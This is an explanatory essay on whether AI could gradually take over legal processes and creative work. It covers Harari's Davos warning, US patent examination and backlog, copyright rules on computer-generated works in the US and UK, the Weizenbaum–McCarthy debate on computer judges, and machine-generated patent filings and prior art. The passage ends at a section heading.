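# Fears that AI could take over legal processes and creative work, and the safeguards proposed

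## The concern, and the legal steps it is about

Since the 1960s, lawyers, programmers and writers have asked what will happen to law and culture when machines do the work that people used to do. The concern is that as software comes to invent, write, draft, examine and judge, authority over law and culture will pass step by step from people to machines without anyone having chosen that result. Researchers who study the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) call the general version gradual disempowerment, a loss of human influence through many small replacements rather than a sudden seizure of power. Other people expect mostly gains, such as medicines found sooner, shorter queues at public offices and legal help for those who cannot afford a lawyer. Governments, courts and patent offices have meanwhile written rules that reserve certain decisions for people. Whether the fear is right and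 whether those rules do anything about it depend on details of legal procedure that most people never encounter.

### Harari's version

Yuval Noah Harari, the historian who wrote *Sapiens*, stated the concern bluntly at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 20 January 2026, as The Christian Post's *Historian Yuval Harari warns AI will take over religion, law and jobs* (2026) reported. "If laws are made of words, then AI will take over the legal system," he said, according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026). He then predicted the same for books and religion.

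Harari argues that a tool waits for a person to decide what to do with it, whereas AI is like a knife that can decide by itself whether to cut salad or commit murder. He says people have always justified their rule over the planet by their ability to think. If thinking means putting words in order, then "AI already thinks better than many of us", and it will take over whatever consists of words. But he said people also have feelings that they cannot put into words, and so far nobody has evidence that AI has any feelings. In every legal system, people argue over the letter of the law and its spirit. Harari expects machines to master the letter, which would make this a dispute between people and machines.

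Harari ended by asking governments whether their countries would recognise AIs as legal persons, able to own property and file lawsuits. Corporations have that status in many countries, as do rivers in New Zealand and certain gods in India, but human executives or trustees make decisions for all of them, whereas an AI could make its own. Harari thought that in ten years it would be too late for leaders to choose, because "somebody else will already have decided it for you". He compared those who put AI to work today with the British king who, according to legend, hired Anglo-Saxon mercenaries to fight his enemies and then lost his country to the mercenaries.

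Irene Tracey, the neuroscientist and Oxford vice-chancellor who chaired the session, doubted the part about authors. She said that a robot that outran Usain Bolt would impress people less than Bolt does, and that she would value a book by Harari above an AI-generated one. Harari answered that people never defined themselves by running. He then asked whether she would take investment advice from a human consultant with a life story or from an AI that had none but gave better advice. I think both have a point, but neither argument settles the matter for both books and law, because readers may well pay extra for a human author, while someone in a dispute over unpaid wages mainly wants to win.

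Eric Xing, president of the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, disputed the forecast on different grounds. On a second Davos panel, summarised in *Live from Davos 2026* (Markovitz, Letzing and colleagues, 2026), he described today's AI as a narrow, language-based capability, very far from physical or social intelligence. Even if he is right, the concern remains for law and writing, because patent applications, novels and judgments consist of language. The linguist Emily Bender of the University of Washington made a more damaging objection, which Dir.bg's *Ювал Ноа Харари* reported in Bulgarian. She argued that talk of AI taking over hides the people and companies who build these systems and put them to use. Software can decide court cases only if a legislature, an agency or a firm gives it that role.

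Her objection points to a gap in Harari's inference. A judgment can take away a family's house because of the judge's office and the legal procedure behind it, and the same text typed by a stranger would bind nobody. A machine that is skilled with words can therefore draft a judgment, but people would still have to give it legal power, either openly, by changing the law, or by signing its drafts without reading them.

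### Patents, copyrights and the people who decide about them

A patent is a right to stop others from making, using or selling an invention, usually for 20 years from the day of the application. It exists only once a government office has granted it, and in return the applicant must publish how the invention works. Before granting a patent, the office conducts an examination to check that the application meets the legal conditions. The invention must be new compared with the prior art, everything publicly known before the application. It must also not be obvious to the "skilled person", an imagined ordinary practitioner in the field.

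Copyright covers books, songs, pictures and computer programs, and it gives its owner control over copying and adapting them. It arises the moment an author writes down or records an original work, and in the United States and the European Union it generally lasts until 70 years after the author's death. American authors must normally apply to register a work before they can sue over it. Because no office has to approve a work before copyright arises, whether a person or a machine made it may not come up until somebody tries to register it or goes to court.

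A patent examiner is an official with technical training who compares an individual application with what was known before. A judge adjudicates, which means deciding a dispute by applying law to facts, and can rule that the examiner should not have allowed a patent. A legislature writes the general rules that both apply and can change them, for instance on who counts as an inventor.

In *Second-Degree Intellectual Property* (2024), the law professor Daniel Gervais writes that theories of intellectual property rights have come and gone since the first Venetian patents, but all rested on the unspoken assumption that a human being stood directly behind the creation or invention. He thinks AI also puts the "human monopoly on making and enforcing law" in "serious jeopardy". People could lose their monopoly on creative work and invention but keep the one on law, or the reverse.

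### Making, deciding and holding

Three things could pass to machines: making a work, deciding its legal fate, and holding the rights in it.

Take a song that a system writes after a user types a one-line request. If the user contributed nothing that the law would count as authorship, the song is AI-generated, and the making has passed to the machine. In the United States the human authorship requirement, the rule that copyright protects only what a human being created, then leaves the song without copyright. People still decide its legal fate, and the machine holds nothing. (A songwriter who uses the same system as a tool for her own song has made an AI-assisted work, and remains its author.)

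AI can also take over legal decisions without inventing or owning anything. For example, a patent office could let software examine a coating that a chemist invented and issue her the patent.

Companies already own patents on their employees' inventions, so a patent's owner need not be the inventor or even a human being. If a legislature gave an AI system legal personality, the capacity to hold rights and duties in its own name, the system could buy a patent on a human invention from its human owner. It would also have legal duties, but courts enforce the law largely through damages, fines and prison, and Gervais doubts that any of these would do much to deter an autonomous system.

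Gervais also offers a thought experiment in which all the transfers have happened. Every human has died, and machines go on issuing patents and copyright certificates to machines for machine-made work. He argues that this would not fulfill the US Constitution's instruction to promote progress, because the framers meant human progress. The argument is persuasive in that scenario but helps much less when people are alive to use a machine-made battery or medicine. Gervais accepts this, as he expects machine output to bring the public real benefits and also to crowd human work out of the market.

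Each of these transfers can happen without the others, so a safeguard against one may not prevent the rest. For example, a rule that only people can be inventors does not limit the use of software to examine patent applications.

### A battery coating, from idea to lawsuit

Suppose a chemist at a small American company finds a thin ceramic coating that keeps a battery's electrode from wearing out. Many people will handle her invention in turn. US law requires a human at some of these steps, while at others people do the work only out of habit.

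Patent law requires the inventor to be a human being who conceived the invention, meaning that they formed in their mind a definite and permanent idea of the complete, working invention. A company's chemist can use software to screen ten thousand compounds and still be the inventor. But if the software arrived at the finished recipe and no person conceived it, the company has no inventor to name.

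**Drafting.** The central part of the application is its claims, numbered sentences that define exactly what others may not do, such as selling a cell whose electrode carries this ceramic in a layer two to ten nanometres thick. People write the claims by custom, though no rule requires it. The law does require a person to sign the papers and take responsibility for them, and the patent office allows only people to practise before it as attorneys or agents.

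**Search.** A person or a machine must look for earlier coatings. People do this by habit, as the law does not require the chemist to search before she files or the office to search by hand. The US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) has been testing an automated AI search in a pilot, which it extended to 1 June 2026 to learn more about how well the search works (Cavanaugh, 2026, *PTAB/USPTO Update*).

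During **examination**, the examiner finds an older patent on a coating eight nanometres thick and objects. The company narrows its claim to a layer of two to five nanometres and argues that nobody would have expected such a thin layer to last. Having a human examiner is mostly a matter of habit. In the US Patent Act, Congress told the office's Director to "cause an examination to be made" and mentioned a "primary examiner", but didn't explicitly require the examiner to be human. It did require the judges of the office's appeal board to be "persons of competent legal knowledge and scientific ability". A court might well interpret the Act as requiring a human examiner, but the text leaves room to argue otherwise.

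**Granting a patent legally requires an officeholder, but hardly any attention from anyone.** The patent must carry the Director's signature, but the Act allows staff to place it there. The office issues thousands of patents a week, and no Director reads them all.

**The parties to a licence must be legal persons, but they need not be human.** The company lets a carmaker use the coating for a fee per battery. Two companies can make that contract, and using human negotiators is a custom rather than a legal requirement. Since 2000, a federal statute has recognised contracts formed by "electronic agents" if the agent's action is legally attributable to the party it binds.

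**The law requires people for some tasks in a lawsuit, but not all.** A rival sells a similar battery, the company sues, and the rival replies that the patent was never valid. Jurors must be adult citizens. Federal judges must be nominated by the president and approved by the Senate, and under the Constitution they serve "during good Behaviour". The Constitution doesn't say that a judge must be human, because there was no reason to say so when it was written. In practice, the ruling is a reserved decision, one that only a human may make. Writing the first draft of the ruling is not reserved, and judges have long left that to their clerks.

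### Why anyone wants automation

The work piles up in the middle of that sequence, where the law requires the least human involvement. The backlog of US patent applications waiting for an initial decision reached about 838,000 in January 2025 and stood at about 756,000 in August 2026, according to *U.S. Patent and Trademark Office*, a November 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. These figures exclude applications that the examiner and applicant are already arguing over, which the patent office counts separately in its total inventory, as USPTO's *Patents data at a glance* explains.

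The battery company waits a long time in the queue without knowing what it owns. The average wait for an examiner's first reply was 19.9 months in fiscal 2024, according to USPTO's *Patent pendency goals*. The law sets a target of 14 months for that reply and three years for the whole process, and each day the office is late adds a day to the patent. Crouch (2026), in *PTA Keeps Score*, put the average extension at 296 days in December 2025, up from about 120 in mid-2021. An extension of that length means that rivals who want to use the coating, and drivers who want cheaper batteries, wait most of another year for the patent to expire.

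The office has responded by requiring each examiner to process more applications, cutting training and expanding the use of AI search tools. In April 2026 USPTO (2026) announced that it had issued more first replies than it received new applications within a fiscal year, for the first time in nearly a decade. It is impossible to tell from these totals how much the software contributed, because the office changed several things at once. GAO also found that the average wait for a final decision had grown by 11 percent since January 2025, and that the share of examiners leaving each year had risen from 2.9 percent in fiscal 2020 to 7.6 percent in fiscal 2025. Unless more examiners stay, GAO thought the office was unlikely to reach its goal of fewer than 599,000 waiting applications before 2031. If the office loses experienced examiners while it adds search software, fewer people will be left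 who would notice what the software missed.

In the courts, the case for automation rests more on cost. A patent suit can cost a small company more than its coating will ever earn, and a lawyer's fee may exceed the modest deposit a tenant is trying to recover. Lawyers call this problem access to justice, meaning whether people can in practice bring a claim and get a decision on it. Without software to draft her claim, the tenant may not bring one at all, so comparing the software with a careful human lawyer misses her situation. But cheap drafting is also available to the landlord, and to the company that files a hundred patent applications where it used to file ten. Each new filing still needs a decision, so cheaper paperwork can lengthen the queue and strengthen the case for automating the decisions as well.

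## 1965 to 1988: first questions about machine authors and machine judges

By the mid-1960s, people were asking the US Copyright Office to register a piece of music composed by a computer and an abstract drawing that was at least partly a computer's work. The Register of Copyrights, who heads the office, wrote in the *Sixty-Eighth Annual Report of the Register of Copyrights* (1966), which covers fiscal 1965, that the crucial question was whether a person had basically written the work, with the computer "merely being an assisting instrument", or whether the work's elements of authorship were "actually conceived and executed not by man but by a machine". These elements included the words, pictures or notes and their selection and arrangement.

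To answer that question, the office has to ask the applicant how the tune was made and trust the reply, because a tune that a composer worked out at a terminal may look the same on paper as one that a program assembled from random numbers. By 1978 its music examiners were asking applicants this, and they registered a computer-made composition only if the applicant had exercised enough control over its production to count as its author.

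### The computer as a typewriter

Congress set up a commission in 1974 to examine several copyright questions, including who owns works made with computers. The *Final Report* of this National Commission on New Technological Uses of Copyrighted Works (CONTU) came out in 1978. It compared the computer to a camera or a typewriter and called it "an inert instrument", which runs only when a person activates it and does only what it is directed to do. The report found no reasonable basis for thinking that a computer contributed any authorship. It concluded that the author was whoever used the computer and that Congress did not need to act.

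Bridy (2016), in *The Evolution of Authorship*, notes that the commission quickly dismissed the possibility that a computer might create something independently. The commissioners said this was too speculative to consider yet, citing a letter from John McCarthy, director of Stanford's artificial intelligence laboratory.

Under the commissioners' modest legal test, an author had to contribute something more than trivial that was recognisably his own, however poor it was as art. If nobody contributed that much, there was no copyright, just as nobody can own the statement "2 + 2 = 4", whether they produce it with a computer or a pencil. Writing the program or supplying the data did not make someone an author of the output. The commissioners compared such people to a novelist, whose permission a translator needs but who does not become the author of the translation.

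CONTU's claim about machines has aged badly, because someone who types a one-line request into a modern system does not direct it to write any particular sentence. Its rule that copyright depends on "at least minimal human creative effort" still works however capable the machine is, and American authorities have applied much the same rule to AI output since 2019. The rule is weak when the user only presses a button. She employs the computer, so the commission's "obvious answer" makes her the author, but she has made no creative effort, so under the rule there is no work for her to be the author of.

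The Office of Technology Assessment, a congressional research agency, doubted the comparison with typewriters in *Intellectual Property Rights in an Age of Electronics and Information* (1986). Its analysts considered it misleading to call programs inert in the way that cameras are, and they left open whether a computer is a co-creator when a person and a program work interactively. Unlike a camera, which records what is in front of the lens, a composing program selects notes, using rules that its programmer wrote without knowing the tune and that its user may never have seen.

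### Who should own the output?

Pamela Samuelson, then a law professor at the University of Pittsburgh, considered the possible owners in *Allocating Ownership Rights in Computer-Generated Works* (1986). She ruled out the machine because copyright exists to give people a reason to create and publish, and a computer will produce output without one.

The programmer has a better claim, since the output would not exist without the program. But the programmer can already charge for the program, and would find it hard to track everything that thousands of customers made with it. Joint ownership would tie together a programmer and a user who may never have met or intended to make anything together. Samuelson also considered leaving the output in the public domain, where anyone could copy it, but users would then have a motive to hide the computer's part in the work.

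She favoured the user in most cases, because the user causes the particular work to exist and can decide whether it is worth bringing to market. This argument rests more on incentives than on creative merit, so it is weaker when users need less incentive. The prospect of ownership may matter to someone who spends an afternoon selecting and editing, but a user who can make a work in four seconds would probably do so anyway.

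### Britain's clause of 1988

British officials at first reached much the same conclusion as CONTU. Goold (2021), in *The Curious Case of Computer-Generated Works*, traces the question through a 1977 committee report, a 1981 consultation and a government white paper of April 1986. The white paper listed three possible authors: whoever wrote the program, whoever originated the data and whoever ran the computer. Officials found that the lack of a special rule caused "no practical problems". The author would be the person who provided the essential skill and labour, and if no human had provided any, there would be no copyright.

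Two years later Parliament passed a special rule after all. Lord Young, the trade secretary, presented the bill as the first copyright legislation in the world to deal specifically with the arrival of artificial intelligence. According to the UK Government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he wanted companies to be able to invest in such systems "with confidence". Ministers were also thinking of weather maps, statistical data and the output of expert systems, which are programs that apply rules collected from specialists. All three were valuable, and it was unclear whether copyright covered them.

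A work is computer-generated if a computer generated it "in circumstances such that there is no human author". An example is a weather map that a program draws from overnight readings while nobody is at the desk. A map that a forecaster sketches on a screen is not computer-generated, because she is its author and has ordinary copyright. The rule covers only literary, dramatic, musical and artistic works.

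Section 9(3) of the *Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988* treats whoever made the "arrangements necessary for the creation of the work" as the author of a computer-generated weather map. The machine therefore cannot own the map. The weather service that installed the program and supplied the readings would presumably qualify as the author, even though it is an organisation and drew nothing itself.

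Identifying the author is harder with a modern chatbot, because one company built the system and a stranger typed the request. The UK Government thinks the author will usually be the person who entered the prompt, but that is not certain. In *Nova v Mazooma* (2006), a dispute between makers of pool video games, the High Court held that the player was not the author of the images shown on screen during play, having contributed no artistic skill or labour and only played the game. A user who types "a sad song about rain" and accepts the first result is rather like that player, except that the user does ask for a song, while the player does not ask for any images.

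The protection is weaker than a human author's. It lasts 50 years from when the work is made, while ordinary copyright in Britain lasts for the author's life plus 70 years. The owner controls copying and sale but has no moral rights, such as the right to be named as the author.

Another part of the Act, however, gives copyright to a literary, dramatic, musical or artistic work only if it is original. In 1988 British courts looked for the author's skill, labour and judgment. Since 2009 they have used a test from EU law, which Britain has kept, and asked whether the work is the author's own intellectual creation and shows free choices and a "personal touch". Under either test, somebody must have supplied the originality. Goold therefore concludes that section 9(3) cannot protect computer-generated works, although it appears to. If a person supplied the originality, that person is a human author,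 and the work is not computer-generated. If nobody did, the work is not original and has no copyright.

Reading "original" as "not copied" for machine-made works would resolve the contradiction. Goold rejects this reading because Parliament used "not copied" as a separate, lower test for sound recordings and films, which need no originality. It would be odd for "original" to mean "not copied" in one part of the Act when another part treats them as different tests. He also cites the white paper as evidence that the ordinary test was meant to apply. That seems weaker, because the white paper advised against any special rule and Parliament then made one. The UK Government accepts that the contradiction exists but thinks a court would be unlikely to hold that the clause can never apply, since Parliament plainly intended it to have some effect. No case has decided the point, so it remains unclear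 what an original work with no human author would look like.

### The proposals to repeal it

Even if a court saved the clause, Goold thinks a legal monopoly over works that nobody originated would still need a special reason. Databases have one, because firms might not pay to compile them if rivals could copy them freely. Performances have another, because they carry something of the performer. He finds that neither reason applies to these works. As pictures become cheaper to generate, people have less need for a monopoly to recover the cost of making them.

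The government was slow to favour removing the clause. Kluwer Copyright Blog's *UKIPO's public consultation on AI and IP* (2022) describes an earlier consultation, in which officials asked whether the clause struck the right balance between encouraging and rewarding investment in AI creativity. In June 2022 ministers decided to leave the law as it was. The government consulted again between December 2024 and February 2025, and said it preferred to remove the clause unless respondents could show that the protection was beneficial.

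The consultation received 11,520 responses, fewer than half of which dealt with computer-generated works. Of those who answered in the online survey, 78 percent opposed keeping the protection. That figure is weaker evidence than it appears, because most responses came from the creative industries and many of those followed templates that campaigners had circulated. The responses from AI companies, which should have benefited from the protection, are better evidence. Few said much about the clause, and OpenAI told the government that repeal would not affect it because it does not claim copyright in what its systems generate.

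About a third of respondents answered a question on how removing the right would affect their own organisation, and 41 percent of these expected a negative effect. Their most common written objection was that repeal would cause confusion and that reform might be better. Some respondents wanted to keep a much shorter right, generally of two to ten years, to match the small effort involved.

Repeal would not necessarily spare human authors from competing with machines, though many of its supporters expected it to. The machine-made picture would still exist, and anyone could copy it for free. An anonymous reviewer of Goold's article worried that unprotected works would sell cheaply and undercut human ones. Whether repeal would help or hurt human authors depends on the buyer. A company that wants a mascot nobody else can use has a reason to hire an illustrator if it can't own the machine's version.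 A café that wants a picture for its menu will take the free one, because it doesn't care who else uses it.

On 18 March 2026 the UK Government proposed to remove the protection "in the absence of evidence of its ongoing value", while continuing to monitor its use. It noted that the United States and China attract more investment in AI than Britain without any equivalent rule. This shows that a country can attract investment without the rule, but it is little evidence of the rule's effect, because investment also depends on market size and the supply of capital. Works made by a person with AI assistance would keep their copyright. Recordings of AI-generated music and video would also remain protected, because British law requires no human creativity for a sound recording or film, and protects a recording of birdsong on the same basis. Anyone could reuse the melody of a wholly AI-generated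 song, but not copy the recording of it.

Newton (2026), in *UK Government Report On Copyright And AI Concludes More Evidence Is Needed*, called even this conclusion "less than definite", and later events have supported her view. Only Parliament can repeal the clause. In a letter of 13 October 2026 (House of Commons, *AI and copyright*, 2026), the chair of the culture committee told the minister that the government had yet to set out what regulatory action it would take on AI and copyright, and asked him which minister was now responsible for the subject. None of her six questions mentioned computer-generated works.

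### What do judges know?

The experts CONTU consulted included McCarthy and Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The two men already disagreed about using computers as judges. In a debate, McCarthy had asked Weizenbaum, "What do judges know that we cannot tell a computer?" McCarthy thought the answer was nothing, and that it was perfectly proper to try to build machines that would decide cases.

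Weizenbaum's unease came from his experience with ELIZA, a simple program he wrote in the 1960s that imitated a psychotherapist by turning people's statements back into questions. Users confided in it even when they knew how it worked, and some psychiatrists thought similar programs might one day treat patients. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he argued that people ought not to give certain tasks to computers, even if computers can do them, and called McCarthy's question "a monstrous obscenity".

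One of his reasons was that nobody yet knew how to make computers wise, so people should not now give them tasks that demand wisdom. He also thought that people learn some things only by having a body, growing up among other people and being treated as one of them, and that no programmer could write all of this down. He also objected on moral grounds that some work depends on respect and understanding between human beings, and that putting a machine in the human's place is wrong even if its answers are good.

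McCarthy answered in a hostile review, *An Unreasonable Book* (1976). He stood by his question on the condition that "tell" meant "eventually tell", and especially for knowledge that one person could reliably teach another. He was therefore making no claim about the machines of 1976, which fits his caution about machine authors two years later. The point about teaching is more interesting, because if an experienced judge has wisdom that she cannot pass on to a new one, the legal system cannot count on the new judge having it either. Weizenbaum's best reply is that the new judge did not need to learn it from her, because both of them have had parents, lost arguments and been afraid, and a court can assume the same of anyone it appoints.

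McCarthy also objected to Weizenbaum's moralising. He wrote that a computer psychotherapist would be moral if it cured people, though he doubted that computer science was advanced enough to produce one. If the same reasoning holds for courts, a computer judge is acceptable when it decides cases well. Their real disagreement was over this standard, because Weizenbaum would not have considered any rate of success enough.

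### Ability and legitimacy

Anthony D'Amato, a law professor at Northwestern University, considered whether computers could replace judges, and whether they should, in his article *Can/Should Computers Replace Judges?* (1977). He took the case for replacement seriously. A program would cheaply apply the same rule to the same facts every time, whoever the parties were, and people could find out where they stood without first paying for a lawsuit. He weighed these benefits against the role judges play in changing the law. Judges meet situations that no legislature foresaw and sometimes find that an old rule no longer makes sense, while a program that only repeated earlier decisions would keep the rule.

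Two kinds of objection recur throughout the dispute. The argument from ability is that the machine would decide badly, because it lacks some knowledge, cannot tell whether a witness is lying, or cannot adapt an old rule. The argument from legitimacy is that the machine has no right to decide, even if it would decide well. Weizenbaum's remark about wisdom is an argument from ability, and by writing "now" he partly acknowledged that it depended on what computers could do at the time. His point about respect is an argument from legitimacy.

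Better machines could answer the argument that machines lack the ability to judge, and researchers have tested language models on judges' work since 2023. But these tests can settle only part of the argument. They can check a program's arithmetic on unpaid wages, but in a hard case, where good judges disagree, there is no agreed answer to check against. A program that agrees with most judges in such cases shows only that it can predict their decisions. If most judges share a prejudice, the program will score well by sharing it.

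The argument from legitimacy never depended on a fault in the machine, so improving the machine cannot answer it. People could answer it, at least partly, by agreeing to give the machine authority. Two companies might agree in advance to let a program settle their disputes, or a legislature might let it decide small claims, with appeal to a human judge. Weizenbaum also gave too little weight to the harm that can come from letting only people judge people. A tenant who waits two years for a human hearing, or gets a harsher ruling because the judge dislikes people like him, might reasonably prefer the machine.

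The copyright debate divides in the same way. CONTU's description of the computer as an inert instrument was a claim about ability, and later machines have made it outdated. Samuelson's point that a computer needs no incentive is about the purpose of copyright, so it holds however well the computer writes.

With judges, though, greater ability can make the problem of legitimacy worse. A program that calculates the interest on an unpaid debt applies a rule that somebody else made and has little power of its own. D'Amato worried that such a program could not develop the law. If a more capable program could decide that a rule from 1890 no longer fits, it would be making law for everyone, and the person who lost under the new rule would have good reason to ask who gave it that authority.

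## From 1994: mass-produced inventions and automated patent examination

In 1994 the physicist Stephen Thaler applied for a US patent on the Creativity Machine, a computer system that was supposed to come up with new ideas on its own. It joined two neural networks, which are programs that learn from examples by adjusting the connections between many simple units. For example, if the first network had learned from a thousand designs for drinking cups, Thaler would disturb its connections slightly so that it produced designs that resembled the examples without copying any of them. The second network, trained on people's ratings of earlier cups, would score the new designs and pick out the best. The patent office granted the patent in 1997, R&D World reported, under the title "Device for the autonomous generation of useful information".

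Calling the machine "autonomous" overstates its independence, because the second network can only apply standards it got from people. If the people who rated the cups never tested whether they were dishwasher-safe, the machine may well recommend cups that melt in the dishwasher.

John Koza, a computer scientist at Stanford, used a method called genetic programming, which imitates breeding. To design an electronic filter, his computers started with thousands of random circuits and simulated what each would do to a signal. The program kept the circuits that came closest to the desired result, swapped parts between pairs of them, made a few random changes and tested the offspring. After dozens of rounds it often had a circuit that worked. *Evolving Inventions* (2003), by Koza, Martin Keane and Matthew Streeter, reported that the method had reproduced circuits covered by other people's patents,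 some only a few years old. In 2005 the US patent office granted the three men a patent on controllers, devices that hold something like an oven's temperature steady, which the method had designed. The patent named the men as inventors. Thaler later forced the question of whether a machine could be one.

Reproducing a patented circuit shows that a program can reach results that an examiner once considered inventive. But Koza's team knew from the earlier patents what the circuit should do, and stating the problem is often a large part of inventing. Both methods also need a fast and reliable way to score each candidate. A computer can simulate a circuit in seconds, but finding out whether a drug is safe takes much longer. That probably explains why machines did not produce inventions in large numbers in the 2000s. Language models have since removed a different obstacle, the effort of writing,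 because they can turn an idea into a patent application whether or not anybody has tested it.

### What 10,000 applications would cost

Perritt, in *Robot inventors, Robot Patents, Robot Examiners, and Robot Patent Prosecutors*, introduces the subject through a fictional patent lawyer who dictates a rough description of an invention. Software then writes the claims, the full description, the abstract and a first set of drawings, and the lawyer spends a couple of hours tidying up. Perritt expects such tools to multiply applications and to bring in more people who file without a skilled lawyer. He also thinks they may push human beings to the margins on both sides, among the lawyers who write to the office and the examiners who write back. (His fictional lawyer already suspects that some of his rejections come from a bot with a stock of form letters.)

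Mukherjee and Chang (2025) warn in *Agentic AI* that if the law gave AI developers the rights to whatever their systems devised, it could create "infinite patent trolls" that endlessly generate and hoard intellectual property. A patent troll is a firm that collects patents to demand money from companies that make things.

AI-drafted patent applications are getting good, so they may not be easy to reject for bad writing. *Tech In-House Attys Say AI Rivals Humans At Writing Patents* (Davis, 2026) reports on an October conference where current and former in-house lawyers from Google and Meta said that, in blind comparisons, experienced attorneys often judged AI-drafted patents better than human-written ones. Both companies develop AI and have an interest in this result, so it would be unwise to rely on it alone.

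A controlled experiment from the same month gives it some support. Market Business News' *AI improved patent drafts, but lasting skill gains depended on experience* describes a working paper by the economist David Autor and six Google researchers, who followed 133 patent lawyers at 11 American firms for three months. Independent attorneys scored the drafts without knowing which lawyers had the AI assistant. Access to it raised quality by 0.34 standard deviations after 10 days and 0.38 after 90. If scores follow a bell curve, the second figure would move a median draft to about the 65th percentile, a useful but modest gain. Google paid for the study, the firms draft patents for Google, and only 91 lawyers completed everything. The study also measured lawyers working with a tool, while the blind comparisons were between AI drafts and human ones.

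The researchers then had the lawyers review an application without AI. Those with at least seven years' experience had improved, while junior lawyers, on average, had not. Someone has to catch the mistakes in AI drafts, and the experiment gives little reason to think that junior lawyers learn to do so by working with AI.

Cheap drafting could hurt a patent office by making it affordable to file applications in bulk. If a company filed 10,000 applications, and each draft took $20 of computing and half an hour of checking at $100 an hour, the total would be $700,000, or $70 per application. Legal Reader's *The Patent Industry Is Moving from AI-Based to AI-Native*, an article that promotes a drafting product, puts the ordinary work between idea and filing at 40 to 80 hours. Even at 40 hours and an assumed $300 an hour, writing the same applications by hand would cost $120 million.

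GAO's *Intellectual Property* (2025) reports that the U.S. patent office had 8,944 examiners and received about 527,000 new applications in fiscal 2024. If an examiner spends 1,500 hours a year on examination, the office has roughly 25 hours for each application, 50 times as long as the company's people spend checking a draft. The company's 10,000 applications would therefore take 250,000 hours, a full year's work for 167 examiners.

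Fees greatly change the company's side of this calculation. Since January 2025, the basic US fees for filing, search and examination have totaled $2,000 for a large company and $730 for a small one that files electronically. Assume also that only one application in 100 ever earns anything.

| | No fees | Small company | Large company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting and checking, per application | $70 | $70 | $70 |
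| Office fees, per application | $0 | $730 | $2,000 |
| Total for 10,000 applications | $0.7 million | $8 million | $20.7 million |
| What each successful patent must earn to break even | $7,000 | $80,000 | $207,000 |

Without fees, one lucky success of almost any value would pay for the other 99 attempts. At the large-company rate, the scheme makes sense only for someone who expects valuable patents, and those patents would have to be worth even more to cover the further costs of arguing with the examiner and issuing the patent.

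Fees help the examiners much less. If an hour of their time costs the office $100, each examination costs $2,500, which even the large company's initial fees don't cover. The office makes up the difference later from charges for issuing and renewing patents, which a mass filer with mostly worthless applications will never pay. The applications also take 250,000 hours to examine, whatever the company paid. The office can use the money to hire, but new examiners need years to become good at the job.

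Another barrier is that each application needs a human inventor and a responsible signatory. According to Market Business News, the patent office said in 2024 that a lawyer's ordinary duty to check what she submits also applies to AI drafts. Half an hour per application would allow only a cursory check, but the office might not find out because it sees only the signature.

### Publishing machine text to block patents

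A company that only wants to stop its rivals from patenting an invention can publish a description of it first. The description becomes prior art, and publishing it requires no patent application, fee or examiner.

Cloem, a French company, turned this into a service in the 2010s. Its software generated large numbers of variants of a customer's patent claim by swapping in synonyms or narrower terms and rearranging the parts. For the battery coating described earlier, it might change "ceramic" to "alumina" and "electrode" to "anode", and move the layer to the other side of the cell. A customer could publish variants of its own patent to stop others from patenting improvements, or variants of a competitor's patent to limit what the competitor could patent next.

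For his 2016 project All Prior Art, the artist and engineer Alexander Reben used a program that cut up the text of American patents and published applications, recombined the pieces and posted the results online by the million. Reben wanted to keep ideas from being patented. He accepted that most of the output would be nonsense, because he needed only a few texts to describe something that somebody would later try to patent.

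In *Patents in an Era of Infinite Monkeys and Artificial Intelligence* (2015), Ben Hattenbach and Joshua Glucoft had already asked whether companies could patent inventions that a computer had produced by brute force, and whether the computer-generated text could prevent other people from getting patents. The title alludes to the monkey that types at random until it produces Shakespeare.

A text can block a patent only if the public could have found it. American courts interpret this requirement broadly. National Law Review's *Disclosure to Generative-AI Tools Can Create Patent Prosecution Risk* (2026) cites *In re Hall*, in which a single thesis counted as a publication because a university library had catalogued and shelved it, so an interested person could find it with reasonable diligence. An open website with a working search box would probably pass. Ten million unsorted files might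 not, because they have nothing comparable to the thesis's catalogue entry. Better search software makes such files a greater threat to inventors, because a text that an AI search can find by its meaning is easier to call accessible.

(The same test can catch an inventor who types her own secret into a public chatbot. Whether that counts as disclosure is an open question, according to Mondaq's *Navigating The Risks Of AI-Assisted Patent Drafting*. American law forgives some of an inventor's own disclosures for a year, but Europe is stricter.)

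The text must also be enabling. As Perritt explains, an earlier document defeats an invention's novelty only if it contains every element of the claim and would let a skilled person build and use the invention without undue experimentation. Most random text fails the enablement requirement. "A pill that cures dementia by blocking protein X" does not show how to make the pill. But a sentence about an electrode with a ceramic layer five nanometres thick might be enough if people in the field already know how to deposit such layers. Machine text is therefore a greater threat to inventions that are hard to think of, such as a simple mechanism, than to those that are hard to make work, such as a drug.

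This test does not depend on whether a human wrote or understood the text. The US statute refers to things "described in a printed publication" or "otherwise available to the public" and does not mention the author.

The burden of proof makes matters worse for inventors. American examiners may presume that a published document is enabling, leaving the applicant to show that it isn't. A lawyer might spend several hours rebutting a paragraph that cost a fraction of a cent to produce. When the question is obviousness, courts even let examiners cite a document for whatever it teaches if what it describes doesn't work as a whole, though the documents taken together must still enable the applicant's invention. If each of the 527,000 applications in a year brought up one machine-written text that took ten minutes to dismiss, the office would also lose about 88,000 hours, or the yearly work of 59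 examiners.

In April 2024 the US Patent and Trademark Office asked the public whether the treatment of an AI-generated disclosure should depend on how much a human contributed to it, and how to treat text that contains invented facts. It also asked at what volume AI-generated text would become an unfair barrier to patents, or make prior art so hard to find that it no longer counts as public.

Respondents disagreed on whether the office needed new rules. Some thought the existing tests of access and enablement were enough, because the legal question is what the public could read, not who wrote it. Others wanted to end the presumption of enablement for text that no person had reviewed, or to exclude such text altogether. Ending the presumption seems better than exclusion, because anyone relying on a machine-written text would have to show that it works, and a good one would still count. But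 an examiner would first have to know that a machine wrote the text, and that is no easier to tell from the page now than it was in 1965, when the Copyright Office had the same trouble with computer music.

### When everybody has an inventing machine

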